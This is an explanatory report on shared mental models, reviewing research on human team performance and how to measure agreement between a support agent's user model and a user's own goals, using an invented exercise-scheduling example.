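# Shared mental models in human-agent teams: the match between an agent's user model and the user's own goals

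## What are a shared mental model, a user model and a self-model?

A shared mental model is knowledge that team members hold in similar form and that lets them anticipate one another and coordinate. Psychologists proposed the idea around 1990 to explain how expert human teams work together. Researchers on human-agent teams, in which people work alongside software agents or robots, later adopted it. Some of them apply it to the relationship between a person and a support agent, which is a software agent that helps the person do what they want or need to do, such as exercising regularly or finishing a project. To help, the agent needs some representation of the person's goals, which may match the person's own understanding of them closely or hardly at all. These researchers want to know whether the agent's help improves as the match gets closer.

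### Mental models in human teams

The idea of a mental model came before that of a shared mental model and concerns a single person. Psychologists first used it to explain how people deal with the machines and systems they operate. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) quotes a mid-1980s definition by Rouse and Morris, who describe mental models as the mechanisms people use to describe a system's purpose and form, explain what it is doing, and predict what it will do next.

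A mental model contains relationships as well as separate facts, as Lim and Klein (2006) point out in *Team mental models and team performance*. The driver of an old car knows that the car has a battery and that the nights are getting colder. The link between these facts lets her predict that the car may not start tomorrow. A mental model also reflects how things look to its owner, so it can be wrong. Someone who pumps the accelerator to start a fuel-injected engine is acting on a mistaken mental model.

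A person working alone needs only a model of the equipment and the job, but team members also have to predict each other. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus trace the extension of mental models to teams back to the psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, who noticed that expert teams can often coordinate without communicating. To do this, the members have to rely on something they already know.

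Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, give the example of a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a flight officer who runs the radar. The pilot probably does not need to know in detail how the radar works, but should know when the radar scope lacks a crucial piece of flight information, so that the pilot can supply it without being asked. This matters most when the flight officer has no time to ask.

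Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) describe a sales team trying to improve its profits. If everyone on the team regards the same minimum figure as success, they have part of a shared mental model. Suppose one seller tracks the profit on each sale while another counts signed contracts. The second will give discounts that the first refuses, and both will think they are doing what the team agreed.

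Later authors repeat the definition of shared mental models from *Shared mental models in expert team decision making* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, 1993). *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) quotes it as "knowledge structures held by members of a team". These structures let each member correctly explain what is happening in the task and know what to expect next, so that members can coordinate their actions and adapt to the task and to each other. On this definition, the knowledge exists only in the individual members' minds, and "shared" means that their models are similar.

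Cannon-Bowers and her co-authors proposed that a team is most likely to be effective if its members share four kinds of content. Lim and Klein describe each kind, and the sales team can supply the examples:

- Equipment: the tools and technology the team works with. The sellers know that the order system rejects any delivery date less than a week away.
- Task: procedures, strategies, conditions in the environment and what to do when something unexpected comes up. They know which customers to call first if a competitor cuts its prices.
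- Team interaction: responsibilities, norms and the usual ways of dealing with each other. They know who approves a large discount, and that she wants the request in writing.
- Team members: each other's knowledge, skills, attitudes, strengths and weaknesses. They know that one colleague is superb with engineers and dreads cold calls.

Researchers often merge the first two kinds into "taskwork" and the last two into "teamwork". The last kind, a member's model of another member, bears most on support agents. In *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance*, Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2011) extend it beyond skills, saying that information about teammates' intentions, personalities, preferences and habits can help a team too. They also allow for nested models, where one agent's model of a teammate includes what the agent thinks the teammate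 believes about the team.

Researchers in this field agree that team members don't need to know all the same things. Jonker and colleagues give the example of an emergency in which a firefighter does not need the details of the injuries that the ambulance crew is treating. Passing on all those details would take time and attention without helping to put out the fire. So it makes sense to define sharedness as the degree to which two or more models agree on the questions that matter for the work, which vary with the team and the situation.

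Accuracy, unlike sharedness, is the degree to which a model agrees with the facts or with an expert standard. Lim and Klein describe teams whose members have the same wrong idea of the priorities. Such a team may coordinate well in pursuit of a secondary goal. For example, all the sellers might agree that the number of contracts matters most while the firm loses money on every one. Experiments can test whether sharedness and accuracy each make human teams perform better, but only if the two are kept distinct.

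### John and the exercise schedule

Chen and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology and the University of Twente, work on agents that support people in changing their behaviour. They illustrate the problem with an invented user, John. In his first conversation with a support agent, John describes his ideal exercise schedule and asks the agent to remind him of it. Later he no longer likes the schedule and wants to change it, but the agent still has the old one. If it keeps reminding him of that schedule, it is doing what he originally asked, but the reminders are no longer useful to him.

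Chen and colleagues also write out a conversation that could repair this. John tells the agent that he does not like the schedule, and the agent asks whether he has lost the motivation to exercise. John says he has not and just wants more variety. The agent asks whether he would like to include anything in particular, and John asks it to add swimming and make its suggestions more random. Chen and colleagues call this kind of conversation an alignment dialogue, in which user and agent try to reach or restore a match between the agent's support and what the user wants or needs.

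What the agent stored in the first conversation is part of its user model. A user model is an agent's representation of a user's goals, values, preferences, habits and circumstances. The user can supply this information directly, for instance in a questionnaire, or the agent can infer it from behavioural data. A simple user model for John might be a list of days and activities. Chen and colleagues describe a richer kind, a semantic user model, which explicitly represents how a user's activities, goals, values and context are related so that the agent can reason about them. An agent with only the list can tell that John skipped a run. If the model also records why he runs, the agent has some basis for proposing another activity that would serve the same purpose.

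John's own understanding of these matters is his self-model. The "self" always refers to the user, not the agent. In the story, John's self-model changed but the agent's user model did not. The agent could detect the change only from what he told it and what it observed of his behaviour, and a skipped session looks much the same whether John is bored with running or has given up on exercise.

Chen and colleagues use "misalignment" both for a gap between the user model and the self-model and for a gap between the agent's support and what the user wants or needs. Using the word only for the second gap is clearer, since either can occur without the other. In one of their research scenarios, the support suits the user by accident, although the user model or the agent's reasoning is wrong. Suppose the agent wrongly records John as injured and suggests swimming to spare his knee. John is delighted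 because he was bored with running. Conversely, the agent may have an accurate record of John's wish for variety but reason badly from it, for example by sending him to the pool on a day when it is closed.

### Goals, values, desires and instructions

"What John wants" can mean several things, and a user model may contain only some of them. John cares about his health, which is a value because he finds it important in general and can never complete it. He intends to exercise three times a week until the summer, which is a goal because he can reach it or miss it. On a wet Tuesday evening he feels like staying on the sofa, which is a momentary desire that may be gone in an hour. In his first conversation with the agent, he said, "Remind me to go running on Tuesdays at six", which is an instruction.

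Of the four, the agent received only the instruction explicitly. John chose it because at the time it served the goal, which in turn served the value. The instruction later became outdated, but the goal did not change. The agent's question about motivation in the repair conversation is therefore sensible, even though its guess is wrong. From John's answer, the agent can learn whether he has dropped the goal or only the plan, and it should act quite differently in each case.

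On the wet Tuesday, John's goals have not changed, but they conflict with what he wants at that moment. He may well be glad the next morning if the agent got him off the sofa. Chen and colleagues see such conflicts between present desires and long-term goals or values as one reason to have support agents. They do not try to decide which side the agent should take, but they refer to a longer list by the philosopher Iason Gabriel of things an AI system might be aligned with, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences as revealed by behaviour, interests and values. An agent could match John on one of these and not on another, so any report that a user model "matches" a user has to specify what it matches.

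### Three overlaps

Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen (2011), in *Shared mental models*, argued that sharedness matters in teams with artificial members as well as in human ones. John and his agent are a slightly unusual team because the goal is only John's, but they have to work together to reach it. There are at least three places to look for overlap between them, and people who say a person and an AI system are "on the same page" may mean any of the three.

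John and the agent each have a model of the task. They may agree on how long a session lasts, what counts as having done it, and what happens when it rains. Of the overlaps between their models, this one is most like the sales team's, where several people have models of the same job.

John also has a model of the agent, some idea of what it can do and how it works. Comparing this model with how the agent really works is mostly a matter of accuracy. When Chen and colleagues discussed support agents with groups of potential users, participants frequently asked why the system did not learn from their behaviour automatically. The researchers took this as a sign of a vague belief that such agents can learn everything by themselves, whereas the agent they had in mind would rely mainly on asking users.

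Finally, the agent has a model of John, its user model, and one can compare it with John's self-model.

These are easy to confuse because, in a support team, the task itself depends on what one member wants. John and the agent can agree on every detail of the Tuesday run, including the route, while the agent's user model omits that he is sick of running. It wouldn't help much if John understood the agent perfectly. He would know that it sends the wrong reminder because it repeats whatever schedule he last gave it, but he would keep getting that reminder until he did something about it.

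This report focuses on the third overlap, between the agent's model of the user and the user's self-model, especially where it concerns goals. Chen and colleagues claim that an agent can give support that better fits what a user wants or needs if its model of the user's goals agrees more closely with the user's own understanding of them. They derive this claim from the theory of human teams. Their own study explored how people would want to talk with a support agent and did not test the claim.

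## Do human teams perform better when their mental models overlap?

Human teams whose members hold similar models of their work tend to coordinate modestly better and get modestly better results, both in the laboratory and in the field. It is less clear how much of this difference is caused by the similarity. Nearly all the evidence concerns overlap between members' models of the task or of teamwork in general. The researchers did not compare one person's model of a teammate's goals with the teammate's own understanding of them, which would be the closest parallel to John and his agent.

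### How overlap could replace talk

An infantry team walks into an ambush. Every soldier has learned that when shots come from the left, the machine gunner returns fire while the others run for cover. The others run because they expect the gunner to fire, and he fires because he expects them to run. Their actions fit together although nobody has spoken. If the gunner had instead learned that everyone falls back at once, the others would be crossing open ground with nobody covering them.

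Theorists of shared mental models think that in expert teams generally, similar models lead members to interpret an event in the same way. Members then form compatible expectations about who will do what, and each can choose an action that fits what the others are about to do. They could get the same result by talking if they had time, so overlap should matter most when the situation is urgent or new and the members depend heavily on each other.

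Lim and Klein mention another way overlap could improve performance, with or without time pressure. Members who organise their knowledge similarly are likely to agree on priorities and strategy. The two sellers who measured success differently, one by profit and the other by contracts, could work at cross purposes even with a week to plan.

### Getting at what is in people's heads

Researchers cannot observe mental models directly, so they have to get people to reveal theirs and then compare the results. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* calls these two stages concept generation and sharedness calculation.

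A common way to measure people's mental models is to ask them how closely ideas are related. Lim and Klein gave each soldier in their study 14 statements about equipment, procedures and tasks, including one that team members are cross-trained to do each other's jobs. The soldier rated how closely related the two statements in each of the 91 possible pairs were, on a scale from one to seven. A program called Pathfinder then turned his ratings into a network that links the statements he considered closely related.

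The researchers measure the similarity between two soldiers' networks by dividing the number of links they share by the number of different links in the two networks combined. If each soldier has 18 links and they share six, there are 30 different links, so their similarity is 6/30, or 0.2. The team's score is the average over all pairs of members.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, describe other ways to measure these models. In concept mapping, people arrange actions or ideas in a meaningful way, such as the order in which the team should do things. In card sorting, they group cards that have concepts written on them. Questionnaires ask them to agree or disagree with statements about the task, which captures what they think but not how they connect ideas. Researchers can also analyse people's descriptions of the work in their own words, which avoids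 imposing the researchers' concepts on them but takes more effort.

Some questionnaires don't measure overlap. In one example from DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's broader meta-analysis, members rated statements such as "We understand each other". Two members can both agree with that statement even if they misunderstand each other.

Lim and Klein point out that relatedness ratings don't record what causes what. Suppose two sellers both rate "we give discounts" and "we make a profit" as closely related. One thinks discounts bring in enough extra customers to raise profits, while the other thinks discounts are the reason there is no profit. Pathfinder would draw the same link for both sellers, and that link would count as agreement.

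Lim and Klein's teamwork statements included "Team members trust each other" and "Team members communicate openly with each other". A high teamwork score therefore means that the soldiers have similar ideas of how trust, communication and effectiveness are related, but not that one soldier understands what another wants, or even what he is like. Some studies come closer by having members map out what each teammate does, but this tests whether they understand each other's roles, not each other's goals.

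### Student pilots and infantry soldiers

In *The Influence of Shared Mental Models on Team Process and Performance* (Mathieu et al., 2000), 56 pairs of undergraduates flew a series of missions in a PC flight-combat simulation. Each student separately rated how concepts about the task were related, and did the same for concepts about teamwork. The researchers then computed how similar the two partners' networks of related concepts were. Pairs with more similar models of either kind had better team processes (coordination, cooperation and communication), and pairs with better processes performed better.

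Once Mathieu and colleagues accounted for these processes, similarity had no significant remaining relationship with performance. This is roughly what one would expect if overlap improves performance by helping people coordinate. With only 56 pairs, though, the study could easily have missed a small direct effect.

A similar laboratory study by Mathieu's group in 2005 had more mixed results. Lim and Klein report that similarity of taskwork models was related to both processes and performance, but similarity of teamwork models was related to neither.

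Lim and Klein tested whether these findings held outside the laboratory, in larger teams with harder jobs. They studied 71 combat teams in the Singapore Army, each with seven or eight conscripts and a sergeant. The army had assigned the soldiers to teams at random and gave all the teams the same training. Ten weeks after the teams formed, the soldiers filled in the relatedness ratings. Three weeks later, each team spent a day carrying out six tasks on a jungle circuit, such as laying an ambush, securing a bridge and evacuating casualties. Trained assessors rated how efficiently and how well the team did each task.

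Teams with more similar models did better. The correlation between similarity and performance was .29 for taskwork models and .21 for teamwork models, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Unlike Mathieu and colleagues, Lim and Klein found a direct relationship. They suggest this may be because combat teams work under such time pressure that they can't coordinate by talking. However, they did not measure team processes, so they could not check whether coordination explained the relationship in their teams too.

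The mental models in these teams overlapped little. The average similarity score was 0.20 for both kinds of model, and most teams scored close to that. By comparison, three army captains who gave the same ratings averaged 0.71 similarity with each other on taskwork and 0.59 on teamwork. The study therefore compares teams that shared, for example, a sixth of their links with teams that shared a quarter, and does not directly test what happens when people agree on most things.

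### Pooling the studies

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus published two meta-analyses in 2010. The narrower one, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, combines the results of 23 studies of how similar team members' mental models are, covering 1,511 teams. Similarity had a correlation of .33 with team performance and .22 with team processes, after an upward correction for the unreliability of the measurements. The uncorrected correlations were .29 and .20.

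The results depend a good deal on how the researchers had elicited the models:

| How researchers elicited the models | Correlation with team processes | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings | .27 | .23 |
| Concept maps or card sorting | .17 | .31 |
| Questionnaires | −.05 | .39 |

Of these three, questionnaires had the highest correlation with performance and almost none with processes. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus infer that agreement in what people know predicts performance, while agreement in how they organise that knowledge predicts both performance and processes. This may be right, but if overlap improves performance by helping people coordinate, a measure of overlap that barely correlates with coordination should not predict performance so well. Perhaps questionnaires pick up agreement about priorities, which could improve results by the other route. They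 might also pick up something else, such as how agreeable people generally are in a team that is doing well. Each row rests on only three to nine correlations, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against reading much into comparisons between particular methods.

The broader meta-analysis covers 65 studies of team cognition, including work on accuracy and on how teams divide up knowledge. For similarity alone, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found a moderate corrected correlation with performance of .30. This means that a team in the half with more similar mental models has about a 60 per cent chance of being in the better-performing half, compared with 50 per cent if there were no relationship. They estimated that the correlation varies a lot between settings, mostly from .05 to .54.

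Part of the relationship between mental model similarity and team performance may come from how researchers score performance. The correlation was .37 when people judged performance and .25 when researchers used an objective measure such as a simulation score. Assessors may give credit for teamwork that looks smooth, regardless of its results. Lim and Klein's assessors could have done this.

The broader meta-analysis also allows a rough test of the idea that overlap matters most when teams have no time to talk. For this comparison, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined similarity with accuracy. As the idea predicts, the correlation with team processes was higher in action teams, such as combat units and sports teams (.33), than in teams that mainly make decisions (.15). But the correlation with performance was lower in action teams (.25) than in decision-making teams (.40). For project teams,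 such as engineering groups, the correlation with performance was .52, though this was based on only three correlations.

So coordination under time pressure can't fully explain why overlapping mental models help teams. If these differences are real, agreement on priorities, which works more slowly, may matter at least as much. That would make the theory more applicable to support agents, since John and his agent are usually not in a hurry.

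In 2017, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues repeated the broader analysis with 128 studies and reported a correlation of .39 between performance and similar or accurate models, up from .32 in the earlier database. Their totals contain a mistake. According to the text, the update added about 1,200 teams but only about 1,300 people, and the performance table covers far more teams than the text gives for the whole database. The mistake may not affect the correlations, but it is a reason not to rely on their second decimal place. The three meta-analyses are also not independent, because the 2017 database contains the older one and the two from 2010 share some studies.

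### Agreeing on the wrong model

Similarity and accuracy are hard to separate in practice, because if every member's model matches the expert's, the members' models must also match each other. But members' models can match each other without matching the expert's, as when the sellers all agreed on chasing contracts while the firm lost money.

Lim and Klein measured accuracy by comparing each soldier's network with the average network of the three captains. Accuracy correlated more strongly with performance than similarity did (.42 against .29 for taskwork models). But accuracy and similarity also correlated with each other at .57, so each one's correlation with performance partly reflected the other's. When Lim and Klein entered both into one statistical model and allowed for differences between the three battalions, both still predicted performance, but similarity had the larger coefficient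 (.32 against .19). It would be rash to say from these data which matters more.

Other studies also disagree with each other. In *Relationships among team ability composition, team mental models, and team performance*, Edwards, Day and colleagues (2006) compared accuracy and similarity in 83 two-person teams learning a complex task, and found that accuracy predicted performance better. Lim and Klein list three earlier studies of accuracy, of which one found a relationship with performance and two did not. In the broader 2010 meta-analysis, the correlations with performance were .34 for accuracy and .30 for similarity, a difference too small to show which is the better predictor.

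Similar mental models should help a team more when the models are good. Lim and Klein tested for this and were surprised to find no sign of it. In 2005, Mathieu's group did find it for teamwork models. Teams performed best when their members shared good models. Interactions like this are hard to detect with a few dozen teams, so Lim and Klein's negative result is not strong evidence against the idea.

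The 2005 study also allowed for more than one good model. It compared the participants with several experts who differed among themselves, and used the term "quality" instead of "accuracy". If several models can be good, similarity can matter even when everyone's model is accurate. In the ambush example, the two drills might be equally good as long as everyone follows the same one. If the gunner has mastered one drill and the rest of the team has mastered the other, they all have excellent models by some expert's standard, but the team is still in serious trouble.

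Accuracy is harder to define for a model of a person's own goals than for the mental models of a team like the soldiers', where there is at least an expert to ask.

### Can a team agree too much?

Team members who think alike may avoid conflict by not examining alternatives critically, which psychologists call groupthink. In *Context-Sensitive Sharedness Criteria for Teamwork*, Harbers, Jonker and van Riemsdijk cite groupthink as a reason not to assume that more sharedness is always better. They trace the concern to the 1993 chapter by Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, who proposed shared mental models and were aware of the problem from the start.

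A defender of shared mental models can reply that the risk of groupthink depends on what the members agree about. In groupthink, everyone settles on the same conclusion too early. A board of directors might instead share the understanding that anyone may object, that the finance director always looks for reasons to say no, and that the chair will ask for objections before a vote. This shared model of teamwork makes premature agreement less likely.

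The data offer the defender some support. Groupthink should do the most damage in decision-making teams, yet similar or accurate models were associated with better performance in those teams too. However, agreement could still start to hurt beyond some point, because the overall correlation can be positive even if the few most uniform teams do badly. Lim and Klein's soldiers, who shared about a fifth of their links, were presumably far from that point.

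Harbers and colleagues also think that the right amount of overlap depends on a team's structure. A manager may need to share a lot of knowledge with each member, while the members need little in common with each other. If a team splits into groups whose tasks hardly depend on each other, only the group leaders may need to share much knowledge across groups. Averaging over all pairs of members, as Lim and Klein did, gives every pair equal weight and would miss these differences.

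### Knowing who knows what

A more basic objection is that teams exist because people know different things. In a design team, one member may be the expert on the user interface and another on the hardware. If they spent their time learning the same things, there would be little point in having both. They need to know whom to ask. Researchers call this a transactive memory system, in which different members hold different knowledge and all of them know who knows what.

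In the broader 2010 meta-analysis, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that transactive memory correlated more strongly with performance (.44) than similar or accurate models did (.32). The gap was wider for team processes (.62 against .29). They concluded that it probably matters more for members to know their own areas and whom to consult about the rest than for everyone to know the same things.

The 2017 update reversed the order for performance. With 63 more studies in the database, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues found .29 for transactive memory and .39 for similar or accurate models. Transactive memory still had the higher figure for team processes, at .44 against .32. Because the performance ranking reversed when the number of studies doubled, it is weak evidence that one matters more than the other.

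The comparison also calls for caution because the figures mostly come from different teams doing different jobs. Only four of the 65 studies in the 2010 database looked at both transactive memory and shared mental models. The measures differ as well. Many studies of transactive memory use a questionnaire that asks members how specialised, credible and well coordinated they think their team is. Coordination is also one of the team processes that transactive memory is supposed to predict, so some of that high correlation may come from measuring coordination twice. In the 2010 data, the correlation between transactive memory and team processes was .68 in studies that used such a global measure and .55 in those that looked only at specialisation.

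A transactive memory system works only if its members agree about who the expert is. If half the design team takes hardware questions to the wrong person, the team gets little benefit from its specialised knowledge. So a team of specialists still needs overlapping mental models, but only on a limited set of questions, which the definition of sharedness already allows.

### Does the thinking happen between people?

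Cooke, Gorman and colleagues (2013), in *Interactive Team Cognition*, object to the whole approach. They argue that team cognition takes place in the interaction between members, so researchers will not find it by measuring how much the members' knowledge overlaps. For example, a cockpit crew might have quite different ideas about the flight but call out every change and query anything odd. On this view, the crew may be thinking very well as a team, and a Pathfinder score taken before take-off would miss it.

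Mathieu and colleagues' result could support either side. They found that similarity between mental models was related to performance only through coordination, cooperation and communication. Proponents of shared mental models will say that the overlap made the interaction go well. Cooke and colleagues could answer that the benefit comes from the interaction, which teams may be able to improve in other ways.

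The best reply to them comes from the broader 2010 meta-analysis. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that team processes and cohesion, meaning how attached members feel to the team, together explained 11.6 per cent of the differences in performance between teams. Adding team cognition raised this to 18.4 per cent. So what members know seems to help predict performance even after accounting for their measured interaction. But "cognition" here includes transactive memory, so the extra 6.8 points can't be attributed to overlap alone, and a cruder measure of interaction would make cognition appear to explain more.

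It seems likely that both matter and that each produces the other. People who work together come to see the job in similar ways, which makes it easier to work together. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus take this view, following earlier work by Kozlowski and Ilgen. This view weakens the practical case for measuring overlap only once, since a team that quickly notices and corrects its differences may do well despite a low score. John's agent did badly with the old schedule partly because its model was out of date and partly because it didn't ask.

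### What the correlations can show

Most of these results are correlations between measured overlap and measured performance, so they show that teams with more overlap tend to perform better. A manager deciding whether to spend a week making her team's models more alike needs to know whether doing so would improve the team's results, and correlations alone don't show this.

Overlap might be a result of success, since teams that do well may stay together longer, talk more and come to see things the same way. Lim and Klein reduced this problem by measuring the soldiers' models three weeks before the assessment, so performance in the assessment cannot have produced the similarity. But the teams had already trained together for ten weeks, and members of teams that did well from the beginning may have developed more similar models as a result.

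A third factor might also produce both similar models and good performance. *Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness* (2010) reports that, among 67 three-person teams in a simulated search-and-capture task, those with higher average cognitive ability had models that were both more accurate and more similar. Such teams would probably do better at the task anyway, so ability could explain some of the relationship between similarity and performance. Local conditions can have the same effect. In Lim and Klein's study, the battalion a team belonged to accounted for 29 per cent of the differences in performance, perhaps because the battalions had different commanders, trainers and assessors. Lim and Klein knew about this effect, so they could allow for it in their analysis.

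Experiments provide only limited evidence about whether similar mental models cause teams to perform better. The broader 2010 meta-analysis separates experiments from other studies, and the correlation between performance and similar or accurate models was almost the same in both (.31 and .32), which suggests that the relationship isn't peculiar to one kind of study. But researchers cannot directly assign a degree of similarity to a team. They can assign training, such as teaching members each other's jobs, and then see whether the members' models become more alike. The same training may also make every member more competent, which would improve the team's performance even if the members' models had not converged.

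To isolate the effect of overlap, an experimenter would have to vary it while keeping accuracy the same. For example, the experimenter could train every soldier equally well in one of the two equally good ambush drills, then randomly form some teams whose members all know the same drill and others whose members know different ones. If the teams that shared a drill did better, overlap would be the obvious explanation, because their members would know no more than soldiers in the mixed teams.

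## How can sharedness be defined and measured?

A simple way to measure how far two models agree is to put the same questions to both and count the matching answers. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen formalized this measure in an early version of *Shared mental models*, published in the workshop proceedings *Coordination, Organization, Institutions and Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (De Vos and Pitt, 2010). With a few adjustments, it can be used to compare an agent's user model with the user's self-model, though they did not use it for that purpose.

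### The same questions for both models

The measure starts from a set of questions, called Q, that matter for whatever the models are for. A model for forecasting the weather should yield an answer about tomorrow's rain, but nobody would judge it on the order of the planets. For John's agent, Q might contain five questions about his goals:

- Why does he exercise?
- How many times a week does he want to exercise?
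- Until when does he intend to keep this up?
- Does he want to do the same activity every time?
- Is he training for a race?

Subject overlap is the share of questions in Q for which both models contain an answer, whether or not the answers match. Agreement is the share of questions in Q for which both models contain equivalent answers. Suppose John and the agent both have an answer to all five questions, and their answers differ only on the fourth because the agent still has the old schedule. Subject overlap is then 5/5, or 1, and agreement is 4/5, or 0.8. Agreement cannot exceed subject overlap, because a question counts towards agreement only if both models contain an answer to it.

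Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen use these two quantities to define a shared mental model. A model M is shared to the extent θ if every member's model has full subject overlap with M and an agreement with M of at least θ. Because each member is compared with M, members may match it better than they match each other. Suppose M is a sales manager's plan and Q contains ten questions about it. If two sellers each answer eight correctly and two incorrectly, they share the plan to the extent 0.8. But if they get different questions wrong, their answers match each other on only six.

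John's case is simpler if his self-model serves as M. He agrees with it completely, so θ depends only on the agent, and here it is 0.8. The arithmetic is the same as for accuracy. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen define "expert accuracy" as agreement with an expert's model, and here John is treated as the expert on himself. They distinguish expert accuracy from "system accuracy", which would require a complete view of everything relevant, including the contents of people's minds. Nobody has that view of John, including John himself. A score of 1 would mean that the agent understands John's goals as he does, even where he is wrong about them.

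### A missing answer and a wrong one

Suppose a second agent never learned whether John wants variety, but matches him on the other four questions. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen treat "not known" as no answer. They also define a third quantity, compatibility, which is 1 minus the share of questions on which the two models contradict each other. Their reason is that Cannon-Bowers and colleagues had asked for compatible models in a team, which need not be identical. The three quantities come out as follows for these two agents and for a third that knows nothing about John:

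| The agent's answers to the five questions | Subject overlap | Agreement | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four match, one is wrong | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Four match, one is missing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| All five are missing | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two agents have the same agreement score, but John would notice a difference between them. The first will keep reminding him to run, while the second has a gap in its user model that it could detect and ask him about. Compatibility distinguishes the two, but it is not enough by itself, because an agent that knows nothing about John never contradicts him and so gets a perfect score.

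Applied strictly, the definition ranks the wrong agent higher. The first agent shares John's self-model to the extent 0.8, while the second does not share it to any extent because its subject overlap is incomplete. The second agent could qualify by guessing, and even a wrong guess would raise its score to 0.8. Requiring full subject overlap makes sense for a soldier who has to act without stopping to ask, but it rewards a support agent for bluffing, so it seems better to report the three quantities separately.

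Other researchers have also found it useful to distinguish incorrect models from incomplete ones. In experiments with human-AI teams, *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* (Walsh, 2023) varied how correct the task models were and how complete the team models were.

John may also not have decided how long he will keep exercising. M then has no answer to the third question, so no agent can have full subject overlap with M, however well it knows him. One could drop the question from Q or count "undecided" as an answer. Counting "undecided" seems better, because an agent that has recorded a date for him is wrong, and the score should reflect that.

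### Models with several parts

A user model usually covers several subjects, and some matter more than others. In their later paper on models with parts, Jonker and colleagues measure sharedness for each part separately, then take a weighted average of the results.

Suppose Q also contains five questions about John's routines, such as when he gets home and what he does when it rains. The agent agrees with him on four of the five questions about goals (0.8) and three of the five about routines (0.6). If goals have a weight of 0.7 and routines 0.3, sharedness is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74. With the weights reversed, it is 0.66. The two scores differ only because of the weights, so a sharedness score means little unless the weights are reported with it.

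In a weighted sum, a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. An agent that agreed with John on every goal but on none of his routines would still score 0.70 with the first set of weights. It would know why he exercises but would remind him to do it while he was driving home. Jonker and colleagues say that the sum suffices for their case study, in which software agents delivered coloured blocks, and they expect other situations to need other ways of combining the parts.

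### How much, what and among whom

Another way to combine the parts is to set a minimum for each. Harbers and colleagues propose roughly this with their "context-sensitive sharedness criteria", which specify how much knowledge a team should share, what knowledge, and among whom. In one of their examples, all members should share their intentions to at least 90 per cent. The two leaders should also share the whole task model and know what the other members can do. Everyone else needs to know only the overall goal and their own tasks.

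John's criteria might require the agent to agree with him on every question about injuries, 80 per cent of those about goals and half of those about routines. An agent that agreed with him on every question about his routines but didn't know about his bad knee would fail, however high its average agreement.

Harbers and colleagues distinguish knowledge of how things are from knowledge of intentions, meaning what team members want to achieve and plan to do. They note that most research on teamwork has looked at knowledge of how things are. John's goals are intentions, which is one more reason why findings about human teams don't automatically apply to him. To keep intentions shared, Harbers and colleagues suggest requiring team members to "inform before doing". Software agents can follow this rule without fail, but John probably won't announce that he is about to walk from the front door to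 the sofa.

The question "among whom" matters even for a team of two, because John might also have a physiotherapist. She and the agent should agree about his knee, but she doesn't need to know when he eats dinner. Harbers and colleagues mention teams in hostile surroundings whose members may be captured and interrogated, where it is safer if most of them know little. John has more ordinary reasons for wanting his employer's fitness scheme to hold little information about him, but they also set an upper limit on how much should be shared. A plain sharedness score has no such limit, because it always treats more sharing as better.

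Harbers and colleagues suggest two uses for such criteria. Designers can treat them as requirements for an agent, and after a failure a team can check whether it failed to meet one of them. Measuring performance alone would only reveal that something had gone wrong.

### Who chooses the questions and the weights?

The choice of Q strongly affects the score. If a designer adds five questions that the agent is sure to answer correctly, such as John's name and date of birth, agreement rises from 4/5 to 9/10 although the agent still has his goals wrong. As a partial remedy, Jonker and colleagues leave out any part of the model that is guaranteed to match. They also leave out parts that the agents cannot use. If John's agent cannot take the weather into account, knowing that he hates rain makes no difference to the support it gives him.

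Someone still has to decide which of the remaining questions matter. Harbers and colleagues leave this to domain experts. It is fairly clear who those experts are in an infantry company, but a sports scientist is an expert on exercise, not on what John wants from it. John could choose the questions himself, but he might leave out ones that have never occurred to him, such as whether he would give up Tuesday runs if they made him too tired to see his friends. It would probably work best for exercise experts to draw up a long list and for John to add to it and set the weights, all before anyone looks at the agent's answers.

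The weights could also come from data. Jonker and colleagues want a measure of sharedness that predicts team performance, and they discuss adjusting the weight of a part based on how teams performed. This is reasonable if the aim is prediction. But if a researcher tunes the weights until sharedness predicts performance, the correlation is not evidence that sharedness improves performance. She would have to test the same weights on new teams or new users.

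### Can a person's answers be compared with a machine's?

Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen chose questions partly because both people and software can answer them. Relatedness ratings like those given by the soldiers in Lim and Klein's study are harder to get from software. However, a count of matching answers can miss how a model is organised. Asking directly about connections can recover some of this information. For example, "Why does he run on Tuesdays?" tests whether the agent has linked the run to John's health, as a semantic user model could.

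Someone also has to decide when two answers are equivalent. The formal definition leaves this to a "background theory", which establishes, for example, that 1.00 metre and 100 centimetres are the same length. Equivalence is harder to establish for goals. John says he wants to "get back in shape", and the agent has stored "three sessions of at least 30 minutes a week". A background theory that treats these as equivalent includes a judgement about what John meant, and that judgement may be exactly what he and the agent disagree about.

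A deeper difficulty arises if the person and the machine describe the world in different terms. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations (2023)* analyses robots that learn what a person wants from demonstrations, corrections or comparisons. The person bases this feedback on the features that matter to them, but the robot interprets it using its own features. If the two sets differ, the robot may learn the wrong thing even from good feedback. John always runs along the river because he likes the view. An agent that represents routes only by length and gradient will conclude that he likes flat ones. Both would answer yes to "Does he like the river path?", but the agent will get the next route wrong. Q would need questions about unfamiliar routes to reveal this mismatch.

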